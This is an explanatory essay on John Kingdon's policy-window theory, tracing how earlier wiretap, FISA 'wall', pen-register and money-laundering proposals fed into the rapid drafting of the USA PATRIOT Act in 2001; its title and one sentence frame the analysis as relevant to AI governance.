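# Shelf-Ready Proposals and Policy Windows: Post-9/11 Legislation and AI Governance

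## How policy windows work

On October 26, 2001, President George W. Bush signed the USA PATRIOT Act, which widened the government's surveillance powers and tightened the rules against money laundering. The bill was more than 300 pages long, and Congress passed it about six weeks after the attacks of September 11. Six weeks is too short to research, draft and negotiate a law of that size from nothing.

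Officials and legislators had proposed many of the provisions years earlier but had failed to get them enacted. Political scientists would say that the attacks opened a policy window, a short period in which a proposal has an unusually good chance of adoption. The term comes from John Kingdon, an American political scientist who conducted more than 240 interviews in the late 1970s with people working on federal health and transport policy. He published the resulting theory in 1984 as *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, and researchers have since applied it well beyond Washington. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, counts 334 journal articles that applied it between 2014 and 2022. The theory can also be applied to artificial intelligence, a subject on which legislators and researchers have written far more proposals than Congress has enacted.

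### Three streams

Kingdon rejected the idea that policymaking follows a fixed sequence in which officials notice a problem, experts compare possible remedies, and legislators pick the best one. Political attention shifts abruptly, while a workable proposal for a major change can take years to develop. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) argue in *Multiple streams analysis* that somebody therefore often has to produce the solution before policymakers care about the problem, because attention tends to move elsewhere before anyone can work through the options from scratch.

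Kingdon took the underlying idea from a 1972 paper on organizations by Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen. They used the term "organized anarchies" for organizations, such as universities, whose members have vague and shifting aims, only half understand how the organization gets its results, and drift in and out of its decisions. They compared each occasion for a decision to a garbage can into which people throw whatever problems and remedies they have, including "solutions looking for issues to which they might be an answer". For example, a university finance office that has long wanted to merge two departments can propose the merger as the cure for a budget shortfall one year and for falling enrolment the next. Whether the merger happens depends a good deal on who takes part in the decision and what other problems and remedies are raised at the same time.

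The 1972 model had four separate flows: problems, solutions, participants and opportunities to choose. Kingdon kept the first two and combined the others into a single stream of politics (Signé, 2026, *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*).

The problem stream consists of the conditions people worry about. Many bad conditions never enter it. People see a condition as a problem when it differs from what they think it should be, and as a public problem when they also think the government should act. Officials learn of problems through disasters, complaints about existing programs, and statistics such as accident rates.

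The policy stream contains the solutions that exist, whether or not they are ready to use. The politics stream determines what is politically possible at a given time. It includes election results, the balance of parties in Congress, pressure from organized interests, and what Kingdon called the national mood, which in practice means what elected officials believe that mood to be.

Each stream runs mostly on its own schedule. A proposal can be in development for a decade while nobody outside a small circle worries about the problem it addresses, and a problem can fill the news when no one has a workable remedy. Kingdon claims that large policy changes become likely when all three streams line up, and that the streams seldom stay lined up for long.

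### Softening up

The policy stream moves more slowly than the others. In it, researchers, congressional staff, budget analysts, academics and interest-group experts develop proposals. Kingdon compared their ideas to molecules that collide, combine and mostly disappear in a "policy primeval soup". In a passage from his book reproduced in the University of Utah's *Garbage Can As a Model of Policy Making*, "ideas are floated, bills introduced, speeches made", and the drafters then amend their proposals in response to the reaction and try again. Kingdon called this long process softening up. New proposals more often recombine old elements than introduce wholly new ones.

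On this view, even a failed bill achieves something, because its sponsors have had to settle on statutory language, its opponents have had to state their objections, and staff on the relevant committees have become used to the idea.

In Kingdon's account, most ideas do not last, and those that do meet several conditions. An idea must be technically feasible, meaning that specialists believe it would work if the government tried it. It must also fit the specialists' values, because they will not spend years refining something they find objectionable. Its likely cost must be tolerable, which is why the version that survives is often slimmed down. Finally, specialists consider whether the public, or the part of it that matters on the issue, would accept the idea, and whether elected politicians have a reasonable chance of being receptive.

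A crisis affects these conditions differently. Judgments about cost and political acceptance are forecasts, and a disaster can change them in a day, so a proposal that looked too expensive or too intrusive beforehand may look modest afterward. Technical feasibility changes more slowly, because even amid public alarm someone has to work out which agency would run a program, what it would measure and how a court would read its definitions. *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* (Cairney, 2017) argues that once attention has turned to a problem, it is too late to produce a new solution.

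A proposal that has come through all this can be called shelf-ready, meaning that it is developed enough before a crisis for Congress to enact it during one with little new work. A finished proposal can also help to keep open the policy window it needs, because, as Cairney and Zahariadis point out, attention to a problem may rise and last only when policymakers know that a solution exists.

### What opens a window

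Kingdon distinguished windows that open in the problem stream from those that open in the politics stream. A plane crash opens a problem window, because officials suddenly have something to fix. A change of president or a new Senate majority opens a political window, because the people now in charge want to act on a problem, even if the problem itself hasn't changed. During a problem window, an advocate needs to show that the proposal answers the event. In a political window, the new officeholders already have a theme, so the advocate needs to show that the proposal fits it.

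Windows also differ in how predictable they are. Budgets recur every year, and elections fall on fixed dates. Some laws contain a sunset clause, which ends a legal power on a set date unless Congress renews it, so Congress has to debate the power again as that date approaches, even if nothing has gone wrong. Howlett (1998), in *Predictable and Unpredictable Policy Windows*, combined the two distinctions into four types. Routine political windows follow the institutional calendar. Discretionary political windows open when individual politicians decide to press an issue. Random problem windows follow accidents and crises. Spillover problem windows open when attention to one issue spreads to a related one, such as from airport security to port security.

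Many policy windows open on a schedule, though disasters attract most of the interest. Kingdon thought it would be a "grave mistake" to treat the policy process as essentially random. Howlett found that mentions of six issues in the Canadian parliament between 1977 and 1992 all rose and fell in fairly regular cycles.

The important concept for unscheduled windows is the focusing event. Kingdon used the term loosely to cover a crisis or disaster, but also a symbol that catches on (the CAT scanner came to stand for the rising cost of medicine) and even a policymaker's personal experience. The political scientist Thomas Birkland (1997), in *After Disaster*, a study of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, defined the term so that researchers could apply it to actual cases. He defined a potential focusing event as sudden and relatively rare. It does harm or reveals the possibility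 of greater future harm, and that harm is or could be concentrated in a particular place or community of interest. Policymakers learn of it at virtually the same time as the public, so they have no chance to settle the matter quietly first.

DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021), including Birkland, concluded in *During Disaster* that the COVID-19 pandemic did not meet this definition, even though it dominated the agendas of Congress and the press. Experts had expected something like it, its harms built up over weeks and months, and it struck everywhere. Officials usually learn of such slow harms through a series of worsening statistics, not all at once as they do with a wreck or an explosion.

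Birkland uses the word "potential" because nobody can tell in advance how much attention an event will get, and attention alone does little to determine whether policy changes. Kingdon had already observed that a disaster may fade quickly unless it reinforces a worry "already in the back of people's minds". Birkland later found, in work Signé summarizes, that the effect also depends on whether the causes are clear and whether organized groups are ready to take up the issue. School shootings in the United States show that an event can meet every part of the definition and still produce little law. Each one gets intense coverage, and DeLeo and colleagues note that the competing sides then flood the debate with their own accounts of the problem to crowd each other out.

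### Coupling and closure

When a policy window opens, someone still has to join a proposal to the problem while politics permits action, a step Kingdon called coupling. This is done by policy entrepreneurs, who invest time and reputation in a particular proposal. They may be senators, committee staff, civil servants, lobbyists or professors. A policy analyst interviewed by Kingdon, and quoted in *The opening of a policy window* (Crossley, 2022), compared them to "surfers waiting for the big wave", who must already be in the water and ready to paddle when it comes.

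*Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland, 2019), a draft conference paper, describes the argument advocates usually make to couple a measure to an event. They argue that the event is evidence that existing policy failed, and that the proposed measure would have prevented the event or reduced the damage. This argument can succeed even if it is wrong. Specialists often develop a measure for one purpose and later attach it to another, and in the weeks after a disaster few people have the time or information to check the fit. In Kingdon's account, a window favors measures that are ready and can plausibly be connected to the event, which may not be the measures that would have prevented it.

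Birkland observes that opponents try to slow the process until the first alarm has passed and the discussion turns to what the remedy would cost. Delay usually works in their favor. The Commons Library's *Resources assessing and opening policy windows*, a collection for campaigners, lists Kingdon's reasons why windows close: the problem appears to have been dealt with, people conclude that the effort won't succeed, the crisis passes, a key official leaves, or no single alternative emerges. The first reason makes a weak law risky for those who wanted a strong one, because once Congress has passed something, members can tell voters that they have acted, and the next window may be years away.

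### From the agenda to a law

Kingdon set out mainly to explain how subjects reach the agenda, the short list of matters that officials are seriously considering at a given time. Many subjects reach the agenda without producing a law. Howlett, McConnell and Perl, in *Kingdon à la Carte*, complain that other scholars have oversold the model as an explanation of policymaking in general. One proposed fix, from Nicole Herweg and colleagues in 2015, splits the process in two. In an agenda window, an entrepreneur couples a problem with a solution and gets a worked-out proposal under consideration. In a decision window, the proposal needs enough votes, and the outcome depends on party numbers, bargaining and who holds a veto.

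In the United States the second window is narrow, because a bill ordinarily has to pass through many stages. A member introduces it in the House of Representatives or the Senate, and it goes to the committee that covers its subject. The committee may hold hearings with outside witnesses. It then debates and amends the text, a step called markup, and votes on whether to send the bill to the full chamber. Most bills never get out of committee. In the House, the Rules Committee proposes how long floor debate will last and which amendments members may offer. The Senate has no general limit on debate, so ending it over determined opposition normally takes 60 of the 100 votes. If the bill passes, the other chamber takes it through a similar process. When the two chambers approve different texts, they can appoint a conference committee of members from both to negotiate a single text, and each chamber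 then votes on it. The president signs or vetoes the result, and Congress can override a veto by a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

The Constitution requires only that both chambers pass the same text and present it to the president. Committee review, hearings and conference rest on the chambers' own rules and habits, which they can set aside. House leaders can bring a bill to the floor that no committee has approved. Under a procedure called suspension of the rules, the House limits debate to 40 minutes and allows no floor amendments, but the bill needs a two-thirds majority to pass. The Senate can pass a bill in moments by unanimous consent if no senator objects. Negotiators can also settle the chambers' differences in private, and if both chambers then pass the agreed text, no conference is needed.

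In an emergency, legislators become willing to use these shortcuts, which skip the stages where they would hear outside testimony and rewrite the text. The initial wording is therefore more likely to become law. This gives a large advantage to anyone who already has a finished draft, especially one that committees examined in an earlier year.

A proposal can also bypass the ordinary stages, with less notice, by joining a legislative vehicle. This is a bill that is likely to pass anyway and can carry other provisions, such as the annual defense bill. A proposal that could never win floor time on its own may become law as one section among hundreds. Cairney and Zahariadis describe how participants rush to attach their pet solutions to major legislation when it looks likely to pass.

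Oil spill law shows the whole mechanism at an ordinary pace. On March 24, 1989, the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran onto a reef in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. Congress had been deadlocked over oil spill cleanup legislation for fourteen years, so the softening up was long finished and the bills were familiar. One obstacle was preemption, or whether a federal statute should override stricter state rules on who pays for a spill. The wreck fitted Birkland's definition closely. It was sudden, the damage lay along one coastline, and television showed oil-soaked animals to voters and legislators at the same time. Birkland doubts that it would have had the same effect in an industrial harbor, or twenty years earlier, before broadcasters could send live pictures from the scene.

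President George H. W. Bush signed the Oil Pollution Act on August 18, 1990, about seventeen months after the spill. The act left the states free to impose stricter liability. The policy window broke a deadlock in Congress, which still followed its normal procedure, including a conference committee.

Ten years before the spill, the partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania also drew the country's attention, but Birkland found that its results were less concrete. The harm was hard to see, and the accident happened when the debate over nuclear power was already highly polarized.

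## Surveillance and money-laundering proposals before the attacks, 1995 to August 2001

In History News Network's *The Patriot Act Wasn't Given Real Scrutiny* (2005), a law professor recalls that many observers saw the PATRIOT Act as a collection of extreme proposals that Congress had repeatedly rejected. This is true of some of the wiretap powers, which House members kept out of two bills in 1996. But Congress had already enacted a few of the older requests in 1998, with little debate, and the Senate had passed others in 2000. The main money-laundering bills never got a floor vote, so neither chamber had rejected them. The dispute over the "wall" between intelligence and criminal investigations had mostly stayed inside the Justice Department and had hardly reached Congress.

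### The 1995 package and what Congress removed

President Bill Clinton sent Congress the Omnibus Counterterrorism Act in February 1995, two years after a truck bomb under the World Trade Center killed six people. The bill, whose sponsors included Senator Joseph Biden of Delaware, dealt mostly with international terrorism. On April 19 another truck bomb, this one set off by Americans, destroyed a federal building in Oklahoma City and killed 168 people. Clinton then asked federal law enforcement agencies what else they needed and sent Congress a second bill in May, as he recounted in his *Statement on Signing the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act of 1996* (Clinton, 1996). So the first bill was ready before the Oklahoma City bombing, and the agencies put together the second within weeks.

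The most contested requests concerned surveillance. Since 1986 criminal investigators had been able to get a roving wiretap, which follows a person across phones or accounts instead of covering a single line, but they had to show a judge that the suspect was switching phones on purpose to avoid interception. The administration wanted them to have to show only that the suspect's conduct had the effect of avoiding interception. Biden complained in the Congressional Record that under the existing test investigators practically had to catch a mobster saying that his home phone was tapped.

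Clinton also proposed adding terrorism to the emergencies in which the Attorney General and two other senior Justice Department officials could approve a wiretap without a court order. The existing emergencies were danger to someone's life and conspiracies that threatened national security or were typical of organized crime. The officials then had 48 hours to get a judge's approval, and if the judge refused, prosecutors could not use the evidence. Another provision would have added terrorism offenses to the crimes for which federal law allows any wiretap. He also asked for easier access to hotel, phone and other records.

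Bob Dole, the Republican majority leader, and Orrin Hatch, the Republican chairman of the Judiciary Committee, introduced the Senate's bill eight days after the bombing and took it to the floor without a markup. When Senator Joseph Lieberman of Connecticut tried to add the emergency power in May, Hatch opposed him. In the debate, printed in the Congressional Record as *Comprehensive Terrorism Prevention Act* (1995), Hatch argued that any plot too urgent to wait for a judge would almost certainly put lives in danger, so existing law already covered it. He also argued that the definition of domestic terrorism was loose enough to include a sit-in that blocked a hospital entrance. Biden replied that if the government could use this power against the Gambino crime family, it should be able to use it against people planning to blow up a building. Senator Arlen Specter, a Pennsylvania Republican,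 pointed out that nobody had given an example of a wiretap that the amendment would allow and current law would not.

In testimony printed with the debate, the policy analyst David Kopel accused some agencies of using the bombing to pass "wish list" legislation unrelated to it. He noted that none of the 976 federal applications for electronic eavesdropping in 1993 concerned arson, explosives or firearms. That figure weakens the claim that investigators had too few wiretap powers, but it excludes intelligence wiretaps, which a separate secret court handled. By Kopel's count, that court had approved 7,553 of 7,554 applications since 1978.

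Roving wiretaps did better in the Senate, which passed Lieberman's amendment to loosen the test for them by 77 votes to 19 in June 1995. Republicans supported it by 37 to 15, according to ProPublica's *Senate Vote 236*. The House was much less willing to loosen the test. In April 1996, Hatch told senators that the old positions on wiretaps had reversed, according to the Congressional Record's *Terrorism Prevention Act* (1996). Twenty years earlier, conservatives had wanted wiretaps and liberals had resisted them. Now some conservatives distrusted federal agents too, because of the deaths in the sieges at Ruby Ridge, Idaho, in 1992 and Waco, Texas, in 1993.

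Gun organizations lobbied those members hard. Gun Owners of America had warned senators that it would count a vote for the original bill as an anti-gun vote, and in its *Summary Of House Debate* it later took credit for the removal of "many, many harmful provisions". Senator Edward Kennedy blamed the National Rifle Association. Lobbies and the people they defeat both tend to exaggerate the lobbies' influence, but here the two sides gave similar accounts of it.

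On March 13, 1996, the House voted 246 to 171 for an amendment to an anti-terrorism bill by Bob Barr, a Georgia Republican. Reuters' *House Votes to Weaken Anti Terror Bill* (1996) reported that the amendment removed the government's proposed authority to label groups as terrorist, which would have made it easier to deport their foreign members. The amendment also prohibited the use of wiretap evidence obtained without a warrant. The House then passed the amended bill 229 to 191. Barr dropped his opposition to key provisions against international terrorism after two Jewish organizations, the American Israel Public Affairs Committee and the Anti-Defamation League, went to see him, according to J. Weekly's *Jewish groups win changes in terror bill* (1996). The conference committee restored the power to designate terrorist groups and a ban on raising money for them.

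Nobody did the same for wiretaps. Bill McCollum, the Florida Republican who chaired the House crime subcommittee, told Biden in conference that roving wiretaps were the most important thing missing from the bill, but that the House would not pass them even as a separate measure. On April 17, Biden tried to send the bill back to conference. Hatch said he too would have liked the wiretap language, but that changing one word might lose the bill in the House. The Senate rejected Biden's motions. When Clinton signed the act a week later, he wrote that Congress had "refused" his wiretap requests.

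He tried again that summer, after TWA Flight 800 exploded off Long Island in what at first looked like terrorism, and a bomb went off at the Atlanta Olympics. Seiger (1996), writing for the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, reported in August that the House had passed another counterterrorism bill without roving or emergency wiretaps.

Congress accepted the looser test for roving wiretaps in October 1998, two months after al-Qaeda bombed the US embassies in Kenya and Tanzania. A conference committee added it to the annual intelligence authorization act, which also let the FBI apply for hotel, car-rental, storage and transport records in intelligence investigations. Barr objected, but the House could only accept or reject the conference text as a whole. By September 10, 2001, criminal investigators therefore had the roving power they had sought in 1995, but intelligence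 investigators had no equivalent until the PATRIOT Act gave them one.

### The wall

Intelligence wiretaps came under a separate law, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA). A judge can approve a criminal wiretap only with probable cause to believe that someone is committing a particular crime, and the target normally learns about the wiretap afterward. A special court approves FISA wiretaps, and it needs probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. The target almost never finds out. FISA counted international terrorist groups as foreign powers from the start.

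Peter Swire, in *The System of Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Law*, describes the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) as a compromise in which the agencies got clear legal authority for secret wiretaps and accepted limits that Congress thought necessary after the abuses of earlier decades. Between 1960 and 1974 the government had justified more than 500,000 investigations by "subversion" alone, apparently without prosecuting anyone for it. One of the limits Congress set required the government to certify that "the purpose" of a FISA wiretap was to obtain foreign intelligence.

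Courts took this to mean the primary purpose. A wiretap could therefore become unlawful once its main use was to build a criminal case, and the agencies might not find out until a judge ruled years later. Stewart Baker, a former top lawyer at the National Security Agency, writes in *Skating on Stilts* that officials responded with a rule of thumb that the less contact between intelligence agents and prosecutors, the better. This separation became known as the wall.

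The wall between intelligence agents and prosecutors hardened after the case of Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who sold the names of the agency's Soviet sources. In 1993 Attorney General Janet Reno approved a warrantless search of Ames's house on intelligence grounds, and the FBI briefed prosecutors on what it found. Ames's lawyers challenged the search, and the government avoided a ruling only because of a plea bargain. In July 1995 Reno issued written procedures that gave a small Justice Department office control over contacts between FBI intelligence agents and prosecutors. Baker had himself argued in 1994 for keeping the wall and perhaps raising it.

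Prosecutors disliked the arrangement. Around 1995 Mary Jo White, the US attorney in Manhattan, asked for FISA wiretaps during the trial of a group that had plotted attacks on New York, because criminal wiretaps had produced nothing. Baker recalls that the Justice office told her she could drop the criminal case or stop asking for intelligence taps. Congress amended other parts of FISA in 2000 but did not change the purpose test. In July 2001 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that coordination between the FBI and prosecutors was still limited. The next month Deputy Attorney General Larry Thompson reminded the FBI to tell prosecutors when an intelligence investigation turned up signs of a serious federal crime, but he left the 1995 procedures in force.

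Meanwhile, the FISA court was becoming stricter about surveillance. It had discovered that the government's applications were often misleading (Swire counts more than seventy-five instances), and in March 2001 its chief judge, Royce Lamberth, wrote a letter barring one FBI agent from appearing before it. Baker writes that the letter frightened the whole counterterrorism staff. In August, FBI criminal investigators in New York learned that an al-Qaeda member had entered the country, but officials told them they could not look for him.

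Baker treats this as the direct result of the wall. The 9/11 Commission later found that the people involved had been confused about the rules and had applied them more strictly than necessary. If the commission was right, the Justice Department could have fixed much of the problem with clearer instructions, without any new law. This may be why Congress had rarely considered lowering the wall. Officials had spent six years arguing over guidelines, and the statute still required that foreign intelligence be "the purpose" of surveillance.

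### The Bremer Commission and the Kyl–Feinstein bill

Congress created the National Commission on Terrorism in 1998, after the embassy bombings. The commission, chaired by L. Paul Bremer, a former State Department ambassador for counterterrorism, published its report in June 2000. It recommended that the Justice Department stop demanding more evidence for FISA applications than the statute required. It also recommended that the CIA exempt terrorist informants from its 1995 rules, under which officers needed special approval to recruit people with a record of serious crimes or human rights abuses. Its other recommendations included a joint task force on terrorist fundraising, tighter control of dangerous pathogens, and a national system for monitoring foreign students.

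The student proposal drew the most criticism, particularly from Arab-American and civil liberties groups. The CIA denied that it had lost useful informants because of its rules. Many of the recommendations needed no legislation, only an order from the president or the head of an agency, but an administration with seven months left had little reason to fight its own departments over them.

Senators Jon Kyl, an Arizona Republican, and Dianne Feinstein, a California Democrat, put several of the recommendations into the Counterterrorism Act of 2000. Both sat on the Judiciary subcommittee that handled terrorism. On October 12, al-Qaeda bombed the destroyer USS *Cole* in Yemen, killing 17 sailors. The sponsors narrowed the bill to meet objections from Patrick Leahy, the senior Democrat on the Judiciary Committee, and the Senate passed it by unanimous consent in November.

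By then the election result was in dispute, and Congress had only a few weeks of work left. The House did not take up the bill, and it expired with that Congress. The bill was also fairly mild. Much of it would have required agencies to review their policies or write reports, which helps explain why no senator objected. Still, Kyl and Feinstein had a text that the Senate had approved less than a year before the attacks, and they returned with Hatch and a new counterterrorism measure on September 13, 2001, as Wong (2005) recounts in *The making of the USA PATRIOT ACT I*.

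### Pen registers and the internet

A pen register and trap-and-trace order lets investigators record whom a person communicates with, but not what they say. A judge had to grant one if a government lawyer certified that the information was relevant to a criminal investigation. Congress had written the law for telephones in 1986, and it still referred to numbers dialed on a telephone line. The Justice Department used it for email anyway, though the legal basis was uncertain. An order was valid only in the issuing court's district, so investigators tracing a hacker through providers in several states had to apply again in each one.

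In February 2000 attackers flooded Yahoo, eBay, Amazon and other large websites with traffic and made them unusable for hours. Later that month Charles Schumer, a New York Democrat, and Kyl introduced a Senate bill to make a single order valid nationwide. FBI director Louis Freeh supported the idea before Kyl's subcommittee in March.

Civil liberties groups reasonably objected that a web address can show exactly what someone was reading, whereas a phone number reveals little about a conversation, and that the judge had almost no power to refuse an order. Swire, then the White House's chief counselor for privacy, led a group of fifteen agencies that drafted a compromise bill to update surveillance law for the internet. Investigators would get nationwide orders that clearly covered online communications. In exchange, email would get three protections that phone calls already had. A senior Justice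 Department official would have to approve an interception, investigators could seek one only for certain serious crimes, and courts would apply stricter rules for excluding illegally obtained evidence.

John Podesta, Clinton's chief of staff, announced the plan in July 2000. The timing was bad because newspapers had just revealed that the FBI was using a system called Carnivore to collect email from internet providers. In September the House Judiciary Committee approved a different bill, by Charles Canady of Florida, which would have made pen-register orders harder to get. The Justice Department opposed Canady's bill. Neither bill reached a floor vote that year.

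Each side had refused to agree without a concession from the other. After the attacks, there was no longer a need to bargain. Congress extended investigators' surveillance powers to the internet and authorized nationwide orders in 2001, but the three email protections were still not law when Swire published his account in 2004.

### Money laundering

Money laundering means disguising where criminal money came from. Banks already had to report large cash transactions and suspicious activity. In December 1998 the federal bank regulators proposed "Know Your Customer" rules, which would also have required each bank to determine what was normal for a customer and watch for departures from it. Bankers objected to the cost, and a public campaign presented the rules as government spying. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation alone received about 250,000 comments, nearly all hostile. The regulators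 withdrew the proposal in March 1999, and the episode made politicians wary of the subject.

Reformers in Congress therefore concentrated on foreign money. In November 1999 Carl Levin, a Michigan Democrat, and his colleagues held hearings on private banking, the service banks offer to very rich clients. Citibank had moved tens of millions of dollars out of Mexico for Raúl Salinas, a brother of the former president, without establishing where the money came from. In another scandal that year, investigators found that billions of dollars from Russia had passed through accounts at the Bank of New York.

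Jim Leach, the Iowa Republican who chaired the House Banking Committee, introduced a bill in March 2000 that the Treasury had helped write. It would have allowed the Treasury secretary to name a foreign country, bank or type of transaction as a major money-laundering concern. The secretary could then order American banks to take special measures, ranging from extra record-keeping to closing the named bank's accounts. The government already had two tools for such cases, a public warning and full economic sanctions, and the bill would have added options between them.

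Leach's committee approved his bill almost unanimously in June, but House leaders did not bring it to the floor. Phil Gramm of Texas, who chaired the Senate Banking Committee, refused to take up the companion bill. The American Bankers Association argued that the Treasury would have too much discretion and that banks were already filing millions of reports a year, many of which nobody read. The complaint about reports had some force, since the government had trouble showing how many convictions they produced. But it concerned routine reporting, while Leach's bill was meant to let the Treasury single out a few bad foreign banks.

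In February 2001, Levin's staff published a long investigation of correspondent accounts, which one bank holds for another. These accounts let a foreign bank's customers move money through the United States without opening an account there. Some of the foreign banks were shell banks, which had a license but no physical office in any country. On August 3, Levin and Charles Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced a bill to bar shell banks from the American banking system and to make banks check the owners of large private accounts and high-risk correspondent accounts. Grassley had also joined John Kerry of Massachusetts in reintroducing the Treasury powers proposed in Leach's bill.

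The new Treasury secretary, Paul O'Neill, doubted that existing rules were worth what they cost. But in June, Senator James Jeffords of Vermont left the Republican Party, which gave Democrats control of the Senate, and Paul Sarbanes of Maryland, who favored legislation, replaced Gramm as chairman of the Banking Committee. In Kingdon's terms, a political window had begun to open three months before the attacks. Sarbanes might have got a bill out of committee that autumn even without them, though the House leadership and the White House would still have been obstacles. The sponsors were thinking mainly of drug traffickers and corrupt officials, and terrorism had played only a small part in the hearings.

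### How far each proposal had got by September 10, 2001

| Proposal | Date and main sponsors | Main opposition | Furthest stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier roving wiretaps in criminal cases | 1995, Clinton, Biden and Lieberman | House conservatives and liberals, gun groups | Passed by the Senate in 1995; enacted in 1998 |
| Emergency wiretaps for terrorism | 1995, Clinton and Lieberman | Hatch, Specter, House conservatives | Debated in the Senate; left out of both 1996 bills |
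| Wiretaps for more terrorism crimes | 1995, Dole, Hatch and Biden | House conservatives | Passed by the Senate in 1995; dropped in the House |
| Easier access to hotel, phone and other records | 1995, Clinton | House conservatives, civil liberties groups | Partly enacted in 1998, for intelligence cases |
| Lowering the wall | 1995 onward, prosecutors | FISA court, Justice Department intelligence lawyers | Recommended; minor changes to guidelines in August 2001 |
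| Bremer Commission measures in the Kyl–Feinstein bill | 2000, Kyl and Feinstein | Leahy, until the sponsors narrowed it | Passed by the Senate in November 2000 |
| Nationwide pen-register orders covering the internet | 2000, Schumer and Kyl; Clinton White House | Civil liberties groups, privacy advocates in the House | Heard in committee |
| Treasury measures against foreign banks and countries | 2000, Leach; 2001, Kerry and Grassley | Gramm, American Bankers Association | Approved by a House committee in June 2000 |
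| Shell-bank ban and checks on foreign accounts | August 2001, Levin and Grassley | Banks | Drafted and introduced, after hearings on the problem |

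## Seven weeks to the USA PATRIOT Act, September and October 2001

On the evening of September 13, 2001, the Senate was finishing its annual bill to fund the Commerce, Justice and State departments. Earlier that day, a bomb threat had interrupted a vote and sent senators outside. Orrin Hatch offered an amendment, the Combating Terrorism Act of 2001, for himself, Dianne Feinstein and Jon Kyl. The funding bill was a good place to attach it because Congress had to fund these departments anyway and the bill already created a Justice Department post to deal with terrorism.

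### The amendment of September 13

The amendment would have let investigators seek wiretaps for terrorism offenses and computer crimes. It would also have made pen register orders valid nationwide, extended them to the internet, and required the CIA to drop its 1995 restrictions on recruiting informants. Much of the rest called for reports from agencies.

Kyl told the Senate that expert commissions and the last FBI director had been pleading for such changes, and that the proposals were "in effect lying on the table waiting for us to deal with them" (Congressional Record, *Departments of Commerce, Justice, and State, the Judiciary, and Related Agencies Appropriations*, 2001).

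Patrick Leahy, who now chaired the Judiciary Committee, had first seen the text about half an hour earlier. He asked how much a section on liability insurance for counterterrorism officers would cost, and nobody knew. He read out a wiretap clause made up mostly of cross-references to older statutes and asked whether anyone could explain it. He also worried that a part-time deputy sheriff could go to federal court and get an order to trace someone's computer traffic. Hatch answered that only US attorneys could use the new provisions. Both were partly right, because the text let state officers obtain orders, as existing law already did, but gave the new nationwide reach only to federal prosecutors. A committee markup would probably have cleared this up in a few minutes.

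Carl Levin, who had also just received the text, asked whether the changes covered all criminal investigations or only terrorism. Hatch confirmed that they went beyond terrorism. Levin said the Senate would clearly adopt the amendment anyway, and it did, by voice vote, which leaves no tally.

The debate ran longer than the 30 minutes or so in Wong's account, which describes Leahy as the only dissenter. Judd Gregg, one of the senators managing the bill, estimated that the supporters alone had spoken for about half an hour before Leahy began his main speech. Thirty minutes is closer to how long Leahy and Levin had had the text.

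Hatch had also filed five short amendments, which the Congressional Record prints after the main one. Each contained a single power from the package, such as wiretaps for terrorism offenses or nationwide pen registers. If the package had run into trouble, he could have offered the amendments one at a time.

### How much the Senate had already passed

Wong writes that nearly half of the amendment's provisions had passed the Senate a year and a half before. His footnote quotes a remark by Kyl that mentions only "some of the provisions" of the Bremer Commission's recommendations. Kyl went on to say that "maybe half" of the amendment embodied those recommendations, which supports Wong's claim better than the remark he quoted. Both men had the date wrong, since the Senate passed the Kyl–Feinstein bill on November 14, 2000, only ten months before the amendment.

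Seven of the amendment's twelve substantive sections have a counterpart in the bill printed in the Congressional Record in 2000, which supports Kyl's claim, at least by number of sections. The seven sections dealt with CIA informants, agencies' legal authority, long-term research, the sharing of wiretap information, terrorist fundraising, dangerous pathogens and liability insurance.

The count is misleading, though, because senators had already voted for most of the studies but few of the new powers. Of the other five, one was a study of the National Guard. The remaining four contained all the new powers for criminal investigators and prosecutors: the pen register changes, wiretaps for terrorism, wiretaps for computer crime, and a wider money-laundering offense. None of these four was in the 2000 bill, but the Senate had approved terrorism wiretaps once, in a different bill in 1995.

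Even the seven matching sections had changed. The 2000 bill would have required the CIA director only to report on the informant rules, including any limits needed to keep the United States from encouraging human rights abuses abroad. In 2001 the sponsors wanted him to rescind the rules. The 2000 bill had also stated that measures against terrorist fundraising must not violate rights of speech, association and equal protection, and the 2001 version left that out. Some reporting deadlines shrank from a year to 60 days. In 2000 Leahy had withheld his consent until the sponsors met his concerns about civil liberties, but he could not stop them when they came back ten months later with fewer safeguards.

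The amendment never became law on its own, but all four of its criminal sections reappeared in the PATRIOT Act, parts of them word for word. Most of the studies did not reappear.

### Two drafts in a week

On the afternoon of the attacks, President Bush told his attorney general, John Ashcroft, to "make sure this can't happen again", according to Wong, who cites the journalist Steven Brill. Ashcroft assigned the drafting to Viet Dinh, who ran the Justice Department's legal policy office. Dinh's staff collected requests from prosecutors and FBI agents and had a bill ready in about a week. A copy dated September 20, formatted as a bill of the U.S. House of Representatives (2001), was 31 pages long, with an explanation of every section.

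Steven Brill's *After* (2003) calls the bill a "prosecutor-written laundry list". Ashcroft sent it out before the White House had reviewed it, and Joshua Bolten, the deputy chief of staff, had to tell him to recall it so that the affected departments could review it. Morton Halperin, a former official and civil liberties advocate whom Wong cites, thought the Justice Department had bypassed the usual review to avoid comments from other agencies. But some of Ashcroft's staff told Brill they thought he liked to keep control and had not grasped how much was on the list.

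The department wanted the pen register and roving wiretap changes and the power to share criminal evidence with intelligence agencies. It also asked to detain foreigners indefinitely if the attorney general certified them as suspected terrorists. It wanted to obtain business records in intelligence cases without going to a judge, and to use evidence from foreign governments' wiretaps that would have been unconstitutional in the United States.

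Leahy's staff wrote a rival bill, the Uniting and Strengthening America Act. He agreed that surveillance law needed updating for the internet but wanted judges to have more say. He also added measures he had long cared about, such as aid to victims of terrorism and more guards on the Canadian border, which runs along his home state of Vermont. On September 19 the two sides exchanged drafts at the Capitol, and Ashcroft asked Congress to act within days.

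Having his own bill strengthened Leahy's position. A week earlier he could only ask questions about the administration's text, but now the administration had to negotiate the differences between two texts with him, the chairman of the committee with jurisdiction.

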